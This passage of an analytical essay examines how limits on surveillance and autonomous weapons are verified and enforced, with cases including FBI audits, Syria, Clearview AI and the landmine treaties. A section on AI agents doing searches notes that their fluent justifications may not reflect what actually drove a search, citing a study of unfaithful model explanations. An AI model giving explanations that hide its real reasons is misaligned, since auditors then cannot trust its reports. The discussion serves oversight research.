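Each court adds the shares in its column and publishes the last two digits of the sum. The three published numbers add up to 240, and the last two digits, 40, are the true total. Court A has seen only one random-looking share of each of the other figures, so it learns nothing about them except what the total reveals. Frankle and his colleagues use a more elaborate version for hundreds of judges, in which the regional courts do most of the calculation. Further proofs can show that the figures match the orders behind the published commitments.

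The system would prove that nobody had backdated or rewritten an order, that a demand met whatever limits a computer can check, and that the totals matched the committed records. It would not prove that the judge had good reasons, or that every order was in the ledger. A company that received a demand with no matching order could report it, but this protection fails if an agency collects data without a company's help or the company doesn't report the demand.

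That makes the design harder to apply to searches under Section 702, because the government already holds the messages and so no company sees the search. The FBI could publish a commitment to each day's search log, and the court could later confirm that nobody had altered it. This would not have exposed the FBI's filter, because the software never logged its use. The ledger would be more useful for revealing changes in secret law. In 2017 Goldwasser and Park proposed that courts publish commitments to classified legal opinions, which would at least show the public that a secret interpretation existed and when the court adopted it.

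No court or intelligence agency is known to have adopted Frankle's system, but its parts work elsewhere. Web browsers rely on public ledgers to detect fraudulent security certificates, and employers in Boston have used a similar joint calculation to measure the pay gap between men and women without showing one another their payrolls. The main obstacle is probably getting agencies and courts to publish figures they now keep to themselves, including how many orders remain sealed.

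### When an AI agent does the searching

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. An analyst could ask one to find out who a foreign hacker had worked with. The agent might read 200 messages, extract 60 American names and search for each one. In some ways this is easier to audit than a person's work, because the software can save the instruction, every search and everything the agent read. Auditors could also run test cases on the same agent, which they can't easily do for an analyst's past decisions. For example, they could give it a file containing an irrelevant American's name and see whether it searches for that person.

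AI agents could produce more searches than auditors can properly review. Last year, the FBI's seven auditors had 7,413 search terms to review, or about 20 each per week. If analysts gave agents 1,000 such tasks a week, the agents would produce 60,000 searches, and each auditor would have about 17 seconds per search. A random sample would reveal a widespread fault, but if one analyst used an agent to look up a former partner, a sample of 300 searches would have only a 0.5% chance of including that one.

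The FBI's batch searches offer some guidance because, like an AI agent, they let one instruction produce many searches. Between 2019 and 2021 auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches, often caused by a single misunderstanding. The FBI then made analysts get a lawyer's approval, at first for large batches and since 2023 for all of them. Few batch searches have failed an audit since, even though their number rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025. A lawyer could similarly approve an agent's task, but couldn't read the names in advance, as with a batch, because the agent finds them as it works. The approval would have to limit what the agent may do with those names, perhaps by requiring it to ask permission before it searches for any American.

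Written reasons would also become less informative, because a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any search, and it may not describe what led to the search. In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Auditors would do better to check whether the messages the agent had read supported the search than to rely on its explanation.

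Automated systems have already caused problems for the surveillance court. One NSA system searched Section 702 data for identifiers tracked under a different legal power, without anyone confirming that each search met the Section 702 standard. The government told the court that suspending these searches would "significantly degrade" the NSA's intelligence reports, and later claimed that its internal policies were strict enough to make the searches compliant. In March 2025 the court found that the evidence did not fully support this claim and asked for more. An FBI system automatically marked some messages in a way that could delay their deletion. The FBI could not work out how many it had kept too long, because its records did not distinguish the automatic marks from those made by staff.

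AI could also single people out without any search being logged. The agencies define a search as using a term, such as a name or a phone number, to retrieve collected messages. A model that read every message as it arrived and wrote a daily list of suspicious people would not need to search for anyone by name. Government lawyers could argue that the model had only sorted the data, which is what the FBI once thought its filter did. The definition of a search would have to cover any process that singles out a person, even if nobody typed that person's name.

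Agencies could also use AI to help with the audits. A model could read all 60,000 justifications and pass the doubtful ones to a person, or block an improper search before it ran. Blocking searches would require software that monitors them almost as they happen. Congress asked the intelligence agencies to study such software for the FBI's existing searches, and in May 2025 they concluded that the bureau lacked the resources to build it within a year.

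## What happens when a breach is found

Software that blocked an improper search would prevent a breach, but most other checks on weapons and surveillance reveal a breach only after it has happened, and somebody then has to act on it. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains from cheating. The consequences he examined ranged from disapproval abroad to military measures by the injured country.

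### Why better detection is not enough

Let *d* be the chance that someone detects a breach, *q* the chance that anyone then imposes a penalty, *P* the size of the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. A violator who weighs costs against benefits will hold back only if

*d* × *q* × *P* > *G*.

Suppose the gain from a breach is 10, the penalty is 50 and the chance of detection is 80%, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone imposes the penalty after detection. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4, so cheating is still advantageous even though the full penalty is five times the gain.

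| Change | Detection | Chance of a penalty | Penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 50 | 4 |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Double the penalty | 80% | 10% | 100 | 8 |
| Triple the chance of a penalty | 80% | 30% | 50 | 12 |

Even if inspectors caught every breach, the expected loss from cheating would rise only to 5. With detection at 80%, the chance of a penalty has to exceed 25% before cheating stops being worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and many officials follow rules without calculating anything, but the rules also have to restrain officials who would cheat if they expected to gain from it.

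An overseer can also deter a breach by stopping it early, which reduces the violator's gain. If the gain builds up steadily and the overseer stops the breach a fifth of the way through, the violator gets 2 instead of 10, so an expected penalty of 4 is enough to deter it.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

When Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons in 2013, the UN Security Council committed to imposing measures if anyone used such weapons there. Two years later, it set up a joint team with the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to identify attackers. The team found the Syrian government responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group responsible for one.

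In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed freezing the assets of 21 Syrian people and organisations and restricting travel and supplies. Nine of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the plan, according to the United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution*. Russia's delegate said the team had relied on "suspicious sources". More seriously, Egypt's delegate pointed out that the team had not accused the people on the list, and Ethiopia's thought the team's evidence was not firm enough. Proof that a government carried out an attack does not establish which officials or companies deserve a penalty, so inspectors may need to investigate that separately.

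That November Russia vetoed a 30-day extension of the team's mandate, and the team ceased to exist. The Council had by then failed four times in three weeks to renew the mandate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017).

No member of the OPCW has a veto, and in 2018 a majority gave the agency its own investigators. They work thoroughly but slowly. They reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements for a report on an October 2016 chlorine attack that injured 35 named people (OPCW, 2026). The report came out more than nine years after the attack. The investigators also have no authority to make a final finding that a country broke the treaty. When they blamed Syria's air force for the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, the agency's director-general said it was "up to the international community to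 take action" (OPCW, 2023).

In April 2021, the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote or hold office in the agency, the Oman Observer reported. No member had received this penalty before, but Reuters (2026) describes it as "largely symbolic". A majority later backed measures to stop the transfer of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria*.

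The heaviest penalties came from outside the treaty. The United States launched airstrikes after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The 2017 strike did not stop government forces from attacking Saraqib and Douma with chlorine the following year. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that the OPCW's investigators have attributed to the government, and none came after the 2018 strikes. This is only weak evidence of deterrence, because by then the government was winning the war and had less need of chemical weapons, and the United States accused it of another chlorine attack in 2019.

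Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents, and the inspectors found undeclared rockets of the type used in a 2013 sarin attack that killed an estimated 1,400 people. The authorities have detained 18 suspects, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026). In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which Newsday describes as a reward for its cooperation. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

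The investigators' years of work may now help prosecutors, so careful verification can be worthwhile even when nobody can act on its findings at the time. But this opportunity came only after a rebel army removed the violator, which treaty designers can't count on.

### Fining Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and charges police forces to search them. It claims to have more than 60 billion photographs. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million and issued four orders that carry further penalties for non-compliance, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The Austrian privacy group noyb says the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total but have found no way to enforce the fines.

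CyberInsider reports that Clearview neither paid these fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data. Much of this account comes from noyb, which is campaigning against the company. But Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) quotes Clearview's chief legal officer calling the Dutch decision "unenforceable". Regulators cannot easily seize money from a company that keeps its offices and assets outside their jurisdiction. A €100 million fine with a 5% chance of collection deters a company that weighs expected costs no more than a €5 million fine it is certain to pay.

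Britain's regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and Clearview appealed again.

The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dispute over whether British law covers work that a private company does for foreign police and security agencies. The campaign group Privacy International argues that only the governments themselves can claim an exemption. If the regulator wins, a lower tribunal must still consider Clearview's objections to the fine itself.

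Losing its data may hurt Clearview more than the fine. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Deletion would take away what the company gained, though inspectors would have to confirm that no copy survived.

American courts can enforce their orders against Clearview, and they have had more effect. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2025 a judge approved another settlement that gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company. Neither settlement stopped Clearview from selling searches to most American police forces.

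### A supplier's remedies in wartime

Suppose an AI company discovers that the Pentagon has used its model to track protesters, in breach of their contract. Terminating the contract or claiming damages would come too late to prevent the tracking. Damages are also a poor remedy because contract law normally compensates a company for its own losses. The company may have lost nothing, and the protesters are not parties to the contract.

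Terminating the contract is also drastic, because it would withdraw the model from translators and mechanics as well as from the people who misused it. The company would lose the revenue from all of them. If a competitor took over the contract on looser terms, the protesters would be no safer.

A company may be unable to withdraw its model during a war, when a breach of its limits on weapons could do the most harm. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that American commanders depended heavily on Anthropic's model Claude, and that if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. That scenario was hypothetical, and Anthropic had offered to help the military move to another supplier. But the military reportedly kept using Claude in Iran even after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain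 risk.

### Courts that let surveillance continue

Judges who find unlawful surveillance can order the government to stop the programme, but they usually order better procedures. In January 2009 the US surveillance court learned that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical safeguard had "never functioned effectively". From March the agency needed the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies. By September the NSA had tightened its procedures, and Walton let it approve its own searches again.

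In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this programme, but let the collection continue while Congress debated a new law. The court later allowed it to run until the end of a transition period. In 2020 another appeals court also found the programme unlawful but upheld the convictions of four men whose case had involved it. The judge in the Hasbajrami warrant case similarly refused to exclude the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

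British judges have shown similar restraint. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had held people's data unlawfully for years, but did not cancel the warrants MI5 had used to collect it.

There are good reasons for some of this caution. A judge who suddenly shuts down a programme may cause an agency to miss an attack, and new procedures can work, as the fall in the FBI's improper searches suggests. Many violations also come from confusing software rather than bad intentions. But an agency risks little by breaking the rules if it expects a court to let it fix its procedures and carry on.

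Courts can do more. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months, and it ordered the companies to delete the data immediately. Because companies held the records, the order was easier to enforce than one against a spy agency would be.

### Why penalties fail

The violator or its allies often control the remedy. Russia could veto sanctions on Syria, and the Pentagon can decide what its own contract permits. Clearview had more limited protection, which came from staying out of European regulators' reach.

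Secrecy makes this worse, because neither victims nor voters can respond to a breach they never hear about. Even when an attack is public, the violator may control the evidence. The OPCW's investigators first got full access to Syria for one of their inquiries only after Assad had fled.

Governments and judges are less willing to stop a system that the government depends on. A general who relies on a model for targeting will resist losing it over a breach, and a judge may hesitate to remove a tool that the government describes as vital. A more useful system also increases the gain from cheating, so deterring a breach requires a larger penalty, which officials are less willing to impose when they depend on the system.

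Competition has the same effect. An army that grounds its drones after a breach gives its enemy an advantage. A country that discovers a rival using forbidden autonomous weapons may respond by building its own. This would restore the military balance, one of the responses Ikle considered, but it would also destroy the agreement between the two countries.

### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

A duty to report breaches mainly improves detection. In the original example, raising detection from 80% to 95% increases the expected penalty for cheating only from 4 to 4.75. Reporting helps much more when it reaches someone willing and able to act than when it reaches a committee that takes no action. The surveillance court's rules require the government to report violations promptly, which is how Walton learned about the NSA's list.

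Officials may also fail to report breaches they don't recognise, so whistleblowers are a useful second source. Edward Snowden's leaks helped end the bulk collection of phone records, but American prosecutors charged him with espionage, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

Using official channels is not always safe either. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took his concerns about waste and privacy to congressional staff and the Pentagon's inspector general before he spoke to a journalist. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. They dropped all ten the following year, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but his career was already over. Employees considering a complaint would probably give his case more weight than a promise of protection.

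American law treats people who report fraud against the government much better. Under the False Claims Act, they can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The government has recovered more than $75 billion under the act since Congress strengthened it in 1986, much of it in cases that whistleblowers started. An engineer might be able to sue a manufacturer that lied about a drone's safeguards to win a contract. The act would not help an officer who knew the army itself was ignoring those safeguards, because the government would have no money to recover.

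### Personal liability

Penalties on organisations may have little effect on the people who decide to break a rule. A company's managers can treat a fine as a business cost, and taxpayers pay if a ministry has to compensate someone. A manager who faces prison has much more to lose, and usually receives only a small part of the organisation's gain.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. The managers would be at particular risk if they travelled to Europe. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator has also said it would investigate whether it could fine them personally. It is too early to judge whether either approach will work.

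Cases from intelligence agencies suggest that personal liability laws do little if nobody enforces them. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to the Senate 12 cases from the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems, often to spy on partners or former partners. Several people resigned or lost pay, but prosecutors charged none of them, although deliberate unlawful surveillance can be a crime. Prosecutors do sometimes bring charges. In 2020 an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, pleaded guilty to altering an email that a colleague relied on in an application to the surveillance court, and he received probation.

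Milder penalties may work better because managers are more willing to impose them. Officials gave fear of punishment as one reason for the fall in the FBI's searches for Americans. But officers and analysts may take the blame for a policy that ministers chose. A law could reduce this risk by naming a senior official who must answer for each system.

### Technical cut-offs

A technical cut-off stops the forbidden use itself, so it can work even if nobody imposes a penalty. OpenAI's safety stack is an example, although the Pentagon could demand its removal.

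In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Elon Musk, who runs the company, refused, and without coverage the attack could not go ahead as planned. The refusal worked, but it let one businessman decide a question of military strategy for a country at war. Relying on suppliers to block forbidden uses means accepting that they may block legitimate ones too.

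A government could reduce this danger by giving the switch to a court or an independent inspector and limiting when they may use it. For example, an inspector might have to give 30 days' notice before disabling a targeting system, which would protect troops in the middle of an operation but could let the breach continue for those 30 days. The plan would fail if the army could run the software on its own computers without the inspector's permission.

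### Permissions that expire

Most penalties require somebody to act against a powerful violator, but with automatic expiry, the permission ends unless somebody renews it. A parliament might permit an armed drone for one year at a time and require an inspector's certificate before each renewal. If this arrangement raised the chance of a penalty in the original example from 10% to 60%, the expected penalty for cheating would rise from 4 to 24.

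The surveillance court had leverage over the NSA in 2017 because the agency's authorization was expiring, and the NSA gave up collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. But renewal can become routine. Congress repeatedly extended several surveillance powers it had created or widened after the attacks of 2001, before letting them lapse in 2020. Expiry can also be slow to take effect. Under Section 702, agencies could keep collecting for months after the law itself had lapsed.

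It also matters whether investigators stay or leave by default. The mandate of the investigators in Syria had an end date, so Russia could remove them with a single veto of its renewal. A better rule would have kept them in place until the Security Council voted to dismiss them.

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a veto could bring sanctions back instead of blocking them. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite objections from Russia and China.

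The mechanism solved the veto problem, but other problems with enforcement remained. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, a year after the United States abandoned the deal, and the Europeans waited six years to respond. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, and Iran did not return to the limits. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar snapback, but countries would have to accept it before any breach occurred. Iran accepted the snapback in return for relief from sanctions that were damaging its economy, and the United States and Russia face no comparable pressure.

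## Whether a ban is easier to verify than a condition

Some bans are easier to verify than conditions on weapons and surveillance, but others are not. Conditions are hard to check, and governments often fail to act on the breaches they find. Many critics conclude that a condition nobody can check should be replaced by a ban. Defenders of conditional permission reply that a ban on autonomy would be just as hard to check, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software.

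### Objects, features and uses

A ban can forbid an object that anyone can see, a feature hidden inside the object, or a way of using it.

| What a treaty forbids | Example | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A visible object | All armed uncrewed vehicles | A drone with a gun or a bomb bay |
| A hidden feature | Software that can select and attack targets | A copy of the software, or signs of testing |
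| A use | Attacks that no person ordered | Records and wreckage from the attacks |

Altmann argues that inspectors could verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles by examining the vehicles from the outside. A drone that carries weapons needs a bomb bay, a gun or attachment points under its wings. Inspectors could visit bases and watch exercises to confirm that an army's drones have none of these, much as they once checked tanks and artillery under a European treaty. This method fails if a treaty bans only autonomy, because adding autonomy could be as simple as flipping a switch in a drone's software, according to Gubrud and Altmann.

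Altmann thinks the wider ban would be best for verification but is no longer achievable, because about 40 countries own armed drones and won't give them up soon. It would also be harder to verify today than his examples suggest. A bomb bay shows that a large drone is built to carry weapons, but the small commercial drones that soldiers in Ukraine arm with grenades look like any hobbyist's until the grenade is attached.

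The narrower ban can be the same rule as a condition. "Armies may use armed drones only if a person orders each attack" and "armies may not carry out drone attacks that no person ordered" forbid the same attacks. An inspector would need the same evidence for both, such as the secure attack records that Altmann proposes. The defenders are right in this case, and rewriting the condition as a ban would not make it easier to check.

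Most proposed bans go further, though. Gubrud and Altmann would also forbid armies to develop, test, produce, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons, which gives other governments more chances to notice a breach. Suppose a weapon passes through six stages (development, testing, production, storage, deployment and use), and outsiders have an independent 15% chance of detecting it at each one. If every stage is illegal, the chance of detecting it at least once is 1 − 0.85^6, or 62%, compared with 15% if only use is illegal.

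A software update skips most of those stages. If an army already has legal drones and only needs to test and use the new software, the chance of detection falls to 28%. Critics therefore have a good case for banning weapons that need their own factories and test ranges, but a weaker one for banning a feature that engineers can add with a software update.

Bans on surveillance have the same problem. Anyone can check a ban on street cameras by walking down the street, but they can't see whether software is running facial recognition on the pictures. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019, and The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers had since asked other forces to run at least five searches for them. Exceptions make checking harder still. The EU bans police from using live facial recognition, with three exceptions, so someone who sees them using it can't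 tell whether they are breaking the law or relying on an exception.

### Two treaties on landmines

Landmines are the closest historical comparison, because governments adopted a set of conditions in 1996 and a ban in 1997. A mine is also a very simple autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it will kill once a soldier has laid it.

*Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) permits anti-personnel mines under several conditions. A standard metal detector must be able to find each mine as easily as it would find eight grams of iron. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must have a self-destruct mechanism that works within 30 days at least 90% of the time. They also need a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Mines laid by hand must meet the same standard unless soldiers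 fence, mark and guard the area. Governments that couldn't comply immediately could postpone some of these requirements for up to nine years.

These conditions are precise but hard to check in the field. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 that have not destroyed themselves after 30 days and 10 that still work after 120 days. A live mine found in the fifth month doesn't prove a breach, because it could be one of the 10. An inspector would have to know how many mines the army laid and when, or test a large sample. The army keeps those records and doesn't have to share them until the fighting ends.

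The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". One newly laid mine is therefore enough to prove a breach if investigators can show that a member's forces laid it.

The convention lets members keep some mines for training, and Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of an international campaign against mines. It also covers only mines that the victim sets off. An American Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier fires it by remote control but illegal if it has a tripwire. So even the best-known weapons ban contains a condition of human control, and investigators who find a Claymore have to find out how soldiers set it up.

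### Members, compliance and stockpiles

| | 1996 protocol | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 107 | 162 |
| United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea | All are members | None is a member |
| Duty to destroy stockpiles | None | Within four years of joining |
| Main checks | Annual reports and consultations | Annual reports, talks with accused members and possible fact-finding missions |

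More countries have joined the ban on mines than have accepted conditions on their use, but the conditions bind the armies most likely to use them. Supporters of the ban chose this outcome knowingly. The United States left the 1997 negotiations after other countries rejected its proposals, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said that supporters "were not prepared to pay any price" for its participation, the Arms Control Association reported. Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons face a similar choice after the deadlock in Geneva.

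Neither treaty has an inspectorate. The protocol's annual conference could not agree on an agenda. Its *Final document* (United Nations, 2025) lists reports from 68 of the 107 members. Russia filed its report on time, although Landmine Monitor says Russian forces have used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Using these mines does not by itself break the protocol. To establish a violation, someone would have to show, for example, that the mines were undetectable or that they stayed active too long outside a fenced area, and no international body has the power to investigate this.

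Members of the Ottawa Convention can authorise a fact-finding mission when they suspect a breach (VERTIC, 2002), but in practice they rely heavily on persuasion. A committee of five members discusses allegations with the accused government, which then investigates itself. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Preliminary Observations* (2025) describes the results in three countries. Sudan's investigators cleared the army of blame in the places they could reach, but they couldn't get to the others. Yemen admitted that its Republican Guard had laid mines in 2011 and sent the case to a military tribunal, but the proceedings stopped. Ukraine repeatedly said it had no verified information about rocket-fired mines that Human Rights Watch had reported in Izium, and later opened a criminal investigation.

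These procedures are weak, so the ban's advantage is that outsiders can do much of the checking. Gubrud and Altmann say that the campaigners' monitoring serves in practice as the treaty's independent and respected verification mechanism. Without access to any military base, researchers can photograph a mine, identify its type and ask who laid it, but they could not check a drone's software this way.

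The ban also removed weapons from storage. Landmine Monitor reports that 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines in 2008 and 2010 and still had stocks in 2025. Other governments know about these breaches partly because people can count a stockpile.

### Did the ban reduce casualties?

Campaigners recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other unexploded weapons in 1999, the year the Ottawa Convention took effect, and about nine a day in 2013. But ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, or 19 a day. About 84% were civilians.

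The ban's successes and weaknesses do not fully explain why casualties fell and then rose. Casualties fell partly because wars in heavily mined countries such as Angola ended and donors paid for clearance. The recent rise came largely from Myanmar, which never joined the ban, and from Syria, where people returned to mined areas after the Assad government fell. The totals also include weapons that the treaties do little to control. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, or about a quarter. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make, caused 2,077.

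Simply comparing members with non-members would also mislead, because governments that expected to need mines were less likely to join. The destroyed stockpiles are better evidence that the ban changed behaviour, since few governments would otherwise have had reason to destroy so many usable mines by a deadline. The ban may even have influenced the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for decades the country made no new anti-personnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It's hard to know how much of this restraint came from the treaty's reputation, and the restraint did not last. In 2024 the United States sent such mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded its main restrictions on using them.

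### Leaving the Ottawa Convention

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. According to Abramson, Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines again. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text doesn't allow suspension and a withdrawal can't take effect while a country is at war. The other members rejected the move, and Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine was using mines.

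The five governments that left the mine ban announced their plans and waited out the six months' notice, so their neighbours knew what was coming and verification did not fail. If the rule had been vaguer, they might have stayed in and interpreted it generously. But even when members can see that the others are complying, a ban still depends on their willingness to stay. These countries had given up mines when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and they wanted them back once that threat seemed possible.

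All five still belong to the 1996 protocol. Any mines they lay must be detectable, and must either deactivate themselves or be kept inside a guarded, fenced area. These conditions still applied when the ban failed, so campaigners who want a ban on autonomous weapons have a reason to support conditions as well.

### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

Some bans have survived without any checks. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not range-finders or other military lasers that may injure eyes by accident. Whether a laser is banned therefore depends partly on its designer's intent. Gubrud and Altmann list this ban among the rules that states regularly respect, although the treaty has no compliance measures.

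However, armies gave up little under the laser ban. A soldier with a rifle can already stop an enemy, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same year. This precedent therefore doesn't show that an unverified ban would hold for a weapon armies badly want.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that even a complete ban can be hard to verify. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate, and vaccine laboratories use much of the same equipment as weapons programmes. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.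 Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

The treaty still had some value because the Soviet Union had to hide its weapons, which made it harder to train ordinary troops with them or threaten anyone openly. But if tens of thousands of people could work on a banned weapon for years without other governments learning the scale of the program, a small team could probably hide a banned feature in a drone.

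### The Red Cross's proposed prohibitions

The Red Cross proposed a combination of bans and conditions for autonomous weapons in 2021. Its first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An example is a weapon that keeps learning after launch and might start attacking a new kind of target. The second would cover weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on four things:

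1. The targets, which must be military by nature, such as tanks.
2. The area, duration and scale of the attack.
3. The setting, which should be free of civilians and civilian objects.
4. Human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The ICRC (2026) kept much of this approach in its August working paper, which recommends prohibiting weapons "designed or used to target humans directly".

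The ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to verify because it concerns a hidden feature. Its opponents make a strong case that predictability depends on the setting as well as the weapon. A system that reliably finds warships at sea may behave erratically in a harbour full of ferries, so an army would need a limit on where it uses the weapon, which is a condition. Testing also takes a lot of work, because engineers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, in settings like those of the real attacks, to be 95% confident that a weapon makes a mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks. They have to start again after a major software update. The ban would still help the lawyers who review weapons, because the army would have to explain each design and the lawyers could reject one that its makers can't explain.

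The proposed ban on targeting people follows the distinction in the Ottawa Convention, which bans mines designed for people and allows mines designed for vehicles. Besides dignity, supporters of the ban cite the risk that a machine may not recognise when a soldier has surrendered and is no longer a lawful target, whereas a tank is a military object wherever it is. Wreckage could sometimes provide evidence of a breach, for example if investigators recovered a model trained on pictures of people.

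Opponents of the ban can answer that soldiers are lawful targets, and that forbidding precise attacks on them may encourage worse ones. An army forbidden to send a small autonomous drone after three gunmen might shell the building they are in. Opponents can also answer that an army could evade the rule by programming the drone to attack motorbikes, which would kill the riders anyway. The first objection would be persuasive if machines could reliably tell fighters from civilians and recognise surrender. Until someone shows that they can, the Red Cross has the better argument, at least in places where civilians are present.

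### Defenders who face radio jamming

Military planners usually give speed as the main reason for autonomy. Altmann thinks the strongest motive is probably to avoid seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought. In Ukraine, jamming has become an equally strong reason. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the operator loses the video feed and control of the drone. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause.

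Suppose a smaller country is defending itself against an invader with powerful jammers. If the law requires a person to control every attack until impact, the defender will lose many of its drones and may lose the war. The argument is that people who live far from the front have no right to impose those losses on the victims of an invasion.

Jamming is a strong argument against requiring continuous control, but much of the problem can be solved while a person still chooses the target. The operator picks a tank on the screen, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A rule that bans autonomous target selection but allows autonomous steering would keep this benefit. Control through an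 optical fibre also resists jamming, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

The remaining problem is a tank so deep in jammed territory that no operator ever sees it. A drone would have to find it by itself, which a complete ban on autonomous weapons would forbid. The Red Cross's proposed rules might allow it if the drone searched a small area that civilians had left and attacked only military vehicles. Jamming is therefore a better argument against a complete ban than against the Red Cross's rules.

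The invader can use the same technology, as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia suggest. If both armies gave up drones that choose their own targets, the defender might be safer than if both had them. But if only the defender complied, it could lose badly, so it has good reason to reject a ban that nobody can verify.

### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, a rule that members of both parties had sought in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, also agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

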